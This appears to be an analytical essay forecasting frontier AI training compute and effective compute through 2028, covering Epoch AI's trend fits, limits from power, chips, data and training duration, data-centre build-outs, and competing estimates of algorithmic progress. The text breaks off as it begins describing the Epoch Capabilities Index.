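The simplest projection starts from a known model and multiplies. The end of 2028 is about 3.5 years after the release of Grok 4 in July 2025, so the projected compute is 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> × *g*<sup>3.5</sup>, where *g* is the yearly growth factor:

- at 4× a year, 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> × 128 = 6.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP
- at 5× a year, 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> × 280 = 1.4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP
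- at 6× a year, 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> × 529 = 2.6 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP

Grok 4 was the largest known training run when it came out, which makes it a risky starting point for a forecast. A record is usually above the trend, partly because its developer made an unusually large effort and partly because a run whose compute is overestimated is more likely to look like a record. Extrapolating from Grok 4 assumes that future models will be above the trend by the same factor.

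For July 2025, the line fitted to the 42 language models gives 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and Grok 4 used 2.7 times that much. For the end of 2028, the line gives 4.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, which is lower than all three projections from Grok 4. However, the line describes a typical top-five model, and the largest model is usually above it. GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 3 each used between 3.5 and 5 times the line's value when they came out. A forecaster estimating the single largest run should therefore multiply the line's value by a typical margin for a record, rather than by the latest record's margin.

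These projections can already be compared with one later record. Our World in Data, using Epoch's figures, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the largest known run at about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Growth of 4× to 6× a year from Grok 4 would have put the record between 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> and 3.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by then. The fitted line gives 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which is much closer to the listed figure.

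The largest model would normally be well above the line rather than on it, so growth may have slowed. From Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra, the record for training compute grew only about 1.7× a year. A possible reason, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, is that the big AI companies have put a lot of compute into experiments to find better training methods before committing to long runs. But about half of Epoch's notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure, so a larger run may be missing from the data.

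Projections from GPT-6 Astra at growth of 4×, 5× and 6× a year reach 2.4 × 10<sup>28</sup>, 4.0 × 10<sup>28</sup> and 6.1 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP at the end of 2028. All three are below the lowest projection from Grok 4, so the choice of starting model affects the result more here than varying the growth rate across its whole 90% interval.

### Why the interval is too narrow

The interval of 4× to 6× covers only uncertainty in the slope. A forecast for a single model also has to allow for scatter around the trend line, which is typically a factor of about 2.2 for the 42 language models. With both included, the 90% range for a top-five language model released at the end of 2028 is about 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP.

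Even this range leaves out errors shared by all of Epoch's estimates. A constant error only moves the line up or down, but one that grows over time changes the slope. If Epoch's figures were right for 2020 but half the true values by 2025, the real growth rate would be 5.5× a year rather than 4.8×.

The range also assumes that the trend will continue, an assumption that would have produced large errors after GPT-3. Applied only to models released up to June 2020, Epoch's method gives growth of 3.2× a year for notable models (interval 2.7× to 3.8×) and 6.9× for the top ten (5.9× to 8.0×). From GPT-3 to Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model at the end of 2023, compute grew 4.2× a year, which is outside both intervals. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at the notable-model rate would have underestimated Gemini Ultra's compute by a factor of 2.7, and the top-ten rate would have overestimated it by a factor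 of 5.7. Epoch notes that 4× to 5× a year fits this period well, but it estimated that rate from data that already included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

One alternative is to define scenarios and calculate the compute in each. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) does this with separate assumptions about investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of training runs. In its median scenario, compute for the largest run grows 4.6× a year until 2030, and the first model above 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP appears in 2028. That model appears in 2027 if investment booms, or in 2029 if spending on the largest cluster levels off at about $30 billion. Extrapolating from Grok 4 at 4× to 6× a year gives a date between March and September 2027.

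## Projecting compute against physical and financial limits

Extending the fitted trend assumes that developers can get the chips, electricity and money for each larger run. Epoch tests this assumption by estimating how much of each input the world could supply by a given year, and then how large a training run that supply would allow.

### The 2024 study

When Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* in August 2024, the largest training runs had used about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and Epoch estimated that training compute was growing 4× a year. Six more years at that rate would bring the largest runs to about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP (5 × 10<sup>25</sup> × 4<sup>6</sup>). Epoch asked whether a shortage of power, chips or data, or delays in communication between chips, would prevent a run of that size by 2030.

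Power looked likely to run short first. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B with about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts (GW). All US data centres combined were using about 20 GW at the time.

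Epoch projected that US data-centre capacity would grow from 40 GW to about 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would get about 8 GW. It would need several sites, because Epoch expected a single campus to have at most 5 GW.

Chips looked less restrictive. A run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch's central estimate was that a single run could have 100 million. The main bottlenecks in chip production were high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory AI chips need) and advanced packaging (the manufacturing step that joins memory and processor in one unit).

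To estimate the data limit, Epoch used a rule of thumb from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which found that training is most efficient with about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so total compute equals 0.3 × tokens<sup>2</sup>. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a run of roughly 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Text alone would fall short, but Epoch expected images and video to make up the difference. It left out synthetic data, which could raise the limit much further.

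The fourth constraint, communication delay, would remain even with unlimited chips. Training software updates the model after each batch of data, so the batches have to run one after another. Larger models have more layers, and the chips must exchange results at every layer, so each batch takes longer. This limits how many batches fit into a run of a given length. Developers can use bigger batches, but beyond a certain size the extra data adds little.

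| Constraint | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Power, several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
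| Communication delay | two to nine months of training | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 1 × 10<sup>32</sup> |

The ranges are wide because many inputs were partly guesses. Epoch gave each input a low, middle and high value and simulated many combinations. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, as far beyond GPT-4 in compute as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. It did not predict that anyone would pay for such a run, which would need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

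The study tested growth of 4× a year, so its conclusion may not hold at the current headline rate of 5×. From the same starting point, six years of growth at 5× would lead to a training run of 7.8 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, about four times the size Epoch judged feasible. On Epoch's assumptions, that run would need more than 20 GW, which is well above its central estimate of 8 GW but within the range for several sites.

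### What has changed since 2024

The industry has expanded faster than Epoch assumed. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, AI data centres in the US will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, whereas the 2024 study projected that 30 GW would be available for them in 2030. Chip supply is also ahead of schedule. Epoch had calculated that world supply would have to reach about 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030 if one developer could get a fifth of it. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, two-thirds of them that year. If annual sales keep growing 2.5× a year, as they have recently, the total sold will pass 100 million during 2027.

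Epoch correctly predicted what would limit chip production. It later found that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processors themselves, were the bottlenecks in 2025 (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*).

Later estimates of the power needed are somewhat higher than the original 6 GW. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Epoch researchers compiled data on more than 500 computing clusters. If those trends continue, the leading cluster in June 2030 would have 2 million AI chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. In a study with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW.

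In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again found that growth could continue to 2030. It named three credible reasons why growth might depart from the trend: a change in investor sentiment or regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and AI automating much of its own research and development, which could speed growth up. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that AI progress will slow because of data or energy bottlenecks, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically.

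In May 2026, an Epoch newsletter described the growth of compute as "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". Its reasoning was that two sources of that growth, longer training runs and a rising share of the world's chips, will run out.

### How long a training run can last

Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer that starts early is tied to older chips and training methods. A competitor that starts later with better ones can finish at the same time with a better model.

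A simple calculation reproduces Epoch's limit on run length. Suppose a run must finish by a fixed date and lasts *L* years, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *r*. The value of the run is proportional to *L* × e<sup>−*rL*</sup>, which is highest when *L* = 1/*r*. Epoch assumes that methods improve 3× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35× a year, so *r* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40. The best length is 1/1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

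Epoch AI's 90% interval for the limit on training time is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The interval is wide mainly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If methods improved only 2× a year, the best length for a training run would be about 12 months. If training time keeps growing 1.4× a year, the central estimate is that runs will reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. In another analysis, Epoch AI assumed a limit of one year, which moved the central estimate to March 2029.

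Until then, training compute can grow 5× a year while the computing power of the chips in use grows only 3.6× a year, if utilisation stays the same. Once runs stop getting longer, the chips' computing power must also grow 5× a year to sustain that pace.

Longer training runs account for about a fifth of the current growth in training compute, less than the roughly one third that Epoch AI has reported. Runs are lengthening 1.4× a year and compute is growing 5× a year, so on a logarithmic scale duration contributes ln 1.4 / ln 5 = 21% of the growth. To contribute a third, runs would have to lengthen 1.7× a year. Epoch's figure comes from its breakdown for frontier models of all kinds since 2018, in which runs lengthened faster and total compute grew more slowly. Epoch repeated it for language models since 2020, although its own figures for them imply between a fifth and a quarter.

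The same analysis also estimates that the computing power used for frontier training runs grows 2.4× a year. Multiplying that by the 1.4× annual growth in training duration gives about 3.4×, well short of the 4.8× a year that Epoch measured for training compute. Only 19 of the 42 models had figures for both compute and duration, so the separate trends describe different sets of models. I would not treat any of these rates as accurate to better than a few tenths.

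### Chip supply and the developers' share of it

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, which is slower than either 3.6× or 5×. It grew roughly 6× in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 set off a surge. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

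The 2.5× combines growth in spending with improvement in chips. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and each dollar buys about 49% more performance than a year earlier, which gives 1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5. If spending levelled off, better chips alone would still increase sales of computing power by about 1.5× a year.

If the compute used in the largest training run grows 5× a year and supply grows 2.5×, the run's share of world supply doubles every year. Developers have outpaced supply because they started with a small share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%, and adding the AI labs of Google and Meta probably still left the total below half. The rest went to uses such as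 recommending posts and advertisements, generating images, and running smaller companies' models.

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Because its chips also became more efficient, its computing power grew about 4× a year, while the world total tripled in 2025. In an example from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows 4× a year while the world total grows 3×. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. If the world total grew 2.5× a year instead, they would reach 80% in about three years.

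After that, the leading developers could grow only as fast as total supply. Sustaining growth of 4× a year would then require spending to rise by 4 / 1.49 = 2.7× a year. Epoch suggests starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, roughly 1% of the world's economic output. Spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. Epoch concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

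Money could become tight sooner. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 finding that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw down savings. However, an August 2026 Epoch case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

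### Data centres

Data centres take long enough to build that forecasters can see much of the next two years' supply in advance. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site typically takes 2.1 years to build. The build times in its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* range from 1 to 3.6 years, and the shortest is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. These figures may be slightly low, because Epoch AI dates each milestone to the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached it. Most gigawatt sites that will open before the end of 2028 should already be under construction.

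Epoch's records of the largest site at each date, combined with its current dashboard, show how quickly single sites have grown:

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,500,000 |
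| October 2027, planned | Goodnight (Google DeepMind) | 2,000,000 |
| January 2028, planned | Hyperion (Meta) | 3,700,000 |

Epoch AI calculates that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year. That is close to the 3.6× a year needed while training runs are still getting longer, but below the 5× needed once they stop getting longer. Based on the planned sites, growth would slow to about 2.2× a year from Colossus 2 to Hyperion. Developers can get around the limits of a single site by training across several, as Epoch AI says Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

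If Meta used all 3.7 million H100-equivalents at Hyperion for an 8.6-month training run at 40% utilisation, the run would reach 3.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Projecting forward from Grok 4's training compute at 5× a year gives 1.4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028. A run that large would take about four sites the size of Hyperion, though training with 8-bit numbers could reduce that to about two.

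These plans can move earlier or later. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gave an expected date of late 2029 or 2030 for Hyperion, about two years later than the date now expected. It argues that scaling slows because bigger clusters take longer to build. If a developer waits for one cluster to open before starting another ten times the size, cluster size can grow 3.2× a year with two-year builds but only 2.2× with three-year builds. Developers can avoid some of this delay by building in phases or starting several sites at once.

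Epoch's data is also incomplete. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Cooling equipment makes very large sites hard to hide, so the other 56% is probably mostly in smaller or less closely watched facilities.

### The trend since mid-2025

Growth of 5× a year from Grok 4 would put the record at about 4.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by December 2026. The listed record, GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, is about a fifth of that, or roughly a year behind the trend. The fitted line gives a lower figure for the same date, about 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but no model with a published estimate has reached that level either.

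Secrecy could explain some or all of the gap. Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025. Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so either could have trained a larger model than GPT-6 Astra that is missing from the data. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra could also be wrong. Epoch's "Likely" label allows for an error of 10×, which would close the gap, though an error of 3× would not.

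A shortage of chips is a poor explanation. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute that year for research and development. At 40% utilisation, half of those chips could complete a run of 4.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in five and a half months.

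OpenAI's use of its chips explains more. If final training runs still take about a tenth of its R&D compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for 2024, they take about 5% of its total compute. A full year on the chips it had at the end of 2025 would supply 2.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, and 5% of that is 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup>, close to the figure for GPT-6 Astra. The match is partly luck, since OpenAI added many chips during 2026, but it shows that experiments and serving users can use enough compute to keep the record at about its listed level. Epoch's 2024 study allowed for a company putting 80% of its compute into one run.

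GPT-5 is the clearest case of a developer choosing a smaller run. It used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI attributes to new methods for reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods allowed a tenfold cut in pretraining compute with no loss of performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training could match a model that previously needed $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more experiments, training material and time while competitors were releasing strong models.

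Epoch expected the effect to be temporary. It cites an estimate that compute for this later training grows 10× every four months. At that rate, later training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining compute after eight months, and further growth would add substantially to the total. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, made a similar argument in a post that Transformer quoted. He expected pretraining to grow again once reasoning methods also needed ever more compute for each further gain.

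Epoch's prediction about GPT-6 was correct. GPT-6 Astra used about 4.5 times as much compute as GPT-4.5, according to the listed estimates. But the two releases were about a year and a half apart, so compute grew only about 2.6× a year between them. By then, the shift to reinforcement learning should have been holding back total compute much less, which suggests that something else was also slowing growth. User demand is one possible cause. In May 2026, an Epoch analysis listed in *AI scaling* found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

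Most likely, the largest training runs have grown more slowly since mid-2025, mainly because developers found better uses for their chips, and missing data makes the slowdown look larger than it is. A forecaster can test this by tracking the number of models above a compute threshold as well as the size of the largest run. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027. The count is less sensitive to a single undisclosed run, although undisclosed runs would still lower it.

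If developers kept training runs smaller by choice, they could also catch up quickly. Starting from GPT-6 Astra, the compute record would reach roughly 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at the end of 2028 if it grew 2.6× a year, or 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> if it grew 5× a year. Hyperion alone could supply most of the higher figure if it opens on time and Meta devotes the whole site to a single run for nearly nine months.

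## Turning compute into capability

A compute projection gives the size of a future training run, but not what the resulting model will be able to do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP should buy a better model in 2028 than in 2026. Forecasters usually allow for this by converting training compute into effective compute, the amount a developer would have needed for the same performance using the methods of a reference date:

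effective compute = training compute × *a*<sup>*t*</sup>

Here *a* is the yearly gain from algorithmic progress and *t* is the number of years since the reference date. Suppose the reference date is September 2026 and methods improve 3× a year. A model trained with 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in September 2028 then has an effective compute of 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> = 1.8 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. If methods improve 6× a year, its effective compute is 7.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

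Growth rates multiply too. When training compute grows 5× a year and methods improve 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation for all the world's AI hardware. It multiplies 1.5× for better chips, 2.5× for investment and 3× for algorithms, and rounds 11.25× down to 10× a year.

The algorithmic factor is the least certain number in these calculations. Published estimates range from about 2× to 60× a year, and one line of research gives reason to doubt that a single yearly factor exists.

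### Estimating algorithmic progress from scaling laws

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance and see how much the compute needed to reach it has fallen. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. But the result depends heavily on the level chosen. In Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed halves every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy but every 20 days for 88%.

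Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing a level by fitting one equation to many models at once. This is the joint Epoch and FutureTech paper behind the commonly quoted figure of 3× a year. It covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, each tested on one of three standard collections of text. The equation starts from the scaling law in DeepMind's Chinchilla study:

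*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*<sup>α</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>β</sup>

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants estimated from data.

*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) shows that if developers split their compute optimally between parameters and data, the avoidable part of the loss falls as compute to the power αβ / (α + β). With Chinchilla's values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, that power is 0.154, so ten times as much compute removes only about 30% of the avoidable loss.

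Ho and colleagues then replaced *N* and *D* with effective values that grow exponentially with the publication date, as though each year's models had more parameters and data than they did. The fit shows how fast these values must have grown to explain the falling loss. Because compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two growth rates. If parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, for example, effective compute would double every 8 months, since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

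Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation on held-out data and estimated that better methods alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.4×. Pooling the ten best versions gave a similar central estimate but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

The estimate implies a gain of about 22,000× when extended over 2014 to 2023. Training compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so it accounts for nearly 60% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. In a separate breakdown of the loss itself, compute accounts for 60% to 95% of the improvement.

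The estimate has weaknesses. Larger training runs and better methods arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. The equation can't distinguish better algorithms from better data, and it covers only pretraining. Ho and colleagues warned that no pair of models in their data showed a gain anywhere near 22,000×, and that some innovations may help only at large scale.

### FutureTech's challenge

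A FutureTech team investigated that last possibility in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), training models themselves to find which inventions had produced the 22,000× gain. Thompson co-wrote both papers.

They began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a model and measure how much more or less compute it then needs. They used a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and recorded the compute each version took to reach the same loss:

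| Change to the model or its training | Compute saving |
|---|---|
| Normalising values before each layer rather than after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a newer training procedure, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

The savings also overlapped. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before the transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate measurements would have predicted 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare measuring a change separately to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car may run worse than the original Model T did because its other parts don't suit the old engine, so the test exaggerates how much the new engine contributed.

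Some improvements were impractical to test at this size, so the team took estimates from other papers: about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better tokenisers (the software that splits text into tokens). These bring the total to about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

The second set of experiments suggests an explanation for most of it. The team trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve of loss against compute to each type. The avoidable loss fell as compute to the power 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the transformer's curve is steeper, its advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an avoidable loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5,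 which takes a larger model.

Removing four of the improvements made since 2017 hardly changed the transformer's slope, which was 0.089 without them. Those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at any size. Changing the training procedure also had little effect on the slope.

The team found one other change whose value depends on scale, which is the switch to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data. Before the Chinchilla study, many developers followed an earlier recommendation to put most of their extra compute into more parameters and relatively little into more data. Chinchilla showed that the two should grow together. The benefit of switching rises with compute, because the imbalance under the earlier recommendation gets worse.

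Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives this reconstruction:

- 352× from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7× from rebalancing parameters and data
- 2.6× from everything whose benefit doesn't depend on scale

Together these make about 3,360×, which is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000× but explains about four-fifths of the gain in logarithmic terms. The first two items, which both depend on scale, make up 88% of the reconstructed total, also in logarithmic terms. For someone training with 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, methods may have improved only about 20× over the decade, less than the 32× that Moore's law gives for hardware.

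### How firm the reconstruction is

The 3,360× estimate relies on a long extrapolation. A model with 29 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter uses about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, and the 2023 budget is 65,000 times larger. If the difference between the two slopes is 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. The higher figure would more than account for the 22,000×.

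The LSTM's slope is the most likely source of error. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers well but have not put similar effort into LSTMs, so better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper and shrink the gap. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this but tested only some alternatives, such as a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than a single-layer one.

The two papers also differ on the transformer. Ho and colleagues estimated its advantage at 6.6× for a budget of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and 7.2× for 10<sup>25</sup>, so it hardly changed with scale. But they had assumed this by using an equation that gave transformers the same percentage cut in loss at every size. Versions of the equation with slopes that change over time fitted nearly as well as the one they chose. The historical data can't show whether scale matters, so the direct experiments deserve more weight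 on that question, though not on the exact size of the effect.

*From AGI to ASI* attributes most gains in efficiency to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. In the FutureTech experiments, by contrast, small improvements overlapped and added up to little, while the move to transformers alone accounted for 72% of the reconstructed gain. If that pattern holds, algorithmic progress should come in rare jumps, and a smooth yearly factor would be a poor guide to any particular three-year period.

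### Why a fixed yearly factor can mislead

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The series gets 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, because each model is larger than the last and the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with size. The same models have a constant 2× advantage over ordinary transformers, so by that measure their efficiency doesn't improve from year to year.

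The rate of 3× a year is measured partly against LSTMs, so a forecaster starting from today's transformers should be wary of it. The transformer's steep curve already includes the extra benefit of scale, so using that curve to convert compute into performance and then also multiplying by 3× a year counts some of the same gain twice.

The 63% also assumes that compute grows 4.1× a year, the rate Epoch found among notable models. If the advantage is a fixed power of compute, the yearly gain would fall to about 39% with growth of 2.6× a year, and to 20% with growth of 1.7×.

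Slower compute growth could hold back new inventions as well. Researchers need compute to run experiments, and an idea that works only at a large scale may look useless in a small test. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which spending on compute feeds into algorithmic progress. Compute and the length of tasks that AI can complete both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Given those steady rates, growth in task length has to be proportional to growth in compute in the model.

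The table applies the same proportionality to effective compute and shows total growth from GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to the end of 2028. The last column assumes methods improve 3× a year when compute grows 5× a year, and correspondingly less when compute grows more slowly.

| Growth in training compute | Training compute | Effective compute, methods always improving 3× a year | Effective compute, methods slowing with compute |
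|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 43× | 550× | 550× |
| 2.6× a year | 9× | 120× | 42× |
| 1.7× a year | 3.4× | 44× | 8× |

Growth between recent record-setting models was 2.6× and 1.7× a year. If the slower rate continues, a forecaster who keeps the fixed factor could overestimate effective compute in 2028 more than fivefold.

Strict proportionality is probably too pessimistic. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that progress on task length sped up in 2024 and 2025 although compute growth did not. It concludes that AI companies can find new approaches, such as large-scale reinforcement learning, that depend less on training compute than people had believed. Compute for experiments may matter more than compute for the final training run, and the two can grow at different rates.

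### Rival estimates

Estimates below 3× come mostly from correcting for bias in the historical data. In a separate note cited by Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill argues that measured efficiency and compute are correlated across published models, and that correcting for this could reduce the estimated gain by about a factor of ten. A tenfold cut would turn 22,000× into 2,200×, or roughly 2.3× a year over the nine years.

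The FutureTech reconstruction is also closer to the 2024 estimate than it first appears. The paper gives 2.1× a year for its own 3,360× gain over eleven years, and 2.8× a year for the earlier study. Over the same eleven years, the earlier study's 22,000× gain would be 2.5× a year. The more important difference for a forecaster is therefore whether the past rate would continue if compute growth slowed.

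Genewein and colleagues report a later, higher estimate from Epoch of about 6× a year. It comes from a 2025 paper that compares models across many benchmarks instead of by how well they predict text. Benchmark scores also reflect improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The 2024 study deliberately excluded these, which could account for much of the difference. At 6× a year, effective compute at the end of 2028 would be five times larger than at 3×.

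Estimates are much higher for catching up with a level of ability that an earlier model has already reached. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives the highest in its title. A commenter thought this was an overestimate, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and because test questions leak into training data. The author agreed these were important limitations, but counted reasoning training as genuine algorithmic progress, just as an earlier analyst would have counted the transformer.

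Such estimates are harder to interpret for reasoning models, which get part of their score from the extra compute they use each time they answer. Epoch's estimate of a tenfold saving in pretraining compute, for example, doesn't account for the fact that running these models takes much more compute.

Prices are another way to measure efficiency. Genewein and colleagues report that a separate FutureTech paper, also led by Hans Gundlach, found that the price of getting a given benchmark score from an AI service fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Some of that drop came from cheaper chips and competition between sellers. For models anyone can download, better algorithms accounted for a drop of about a factor of 3 a year. An Epoch study found a faster average decline, by a factor of 13 a year.

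The price studies' agreement with the 3× figure for training is weak support for that figure, because they measure the compute needed to run a model. Developers can reduce that compute by training a small model for longer or on the output of a larger one. Both methods make the small model cheaper to use but may increase the compute needed to create it. Falling prices are better evidence about how quickly an existing ability will spread than about when a new one will appear.

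### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Effective compute is still an input, so to check whether it tracks ability, a forecaster needs a measure of ability that covers many years. Most benchmarks don't stay useful that long, because early models score close to zero on a hard test and a few years later every leading model scores close to 100%.

The ECI gets around this by combining benchmarks (37 of them, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Many models have scores on both an older, easier benchmark and a newer, harder one. Those scores show how much harder the newer benchmark is, which lets Epoch place all the benchmarks and models on a single scale. Epoch can then compare two models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

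The statistical method, item response theory, is one that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the calculation for a mathematics index built to be comparable with the ECI:

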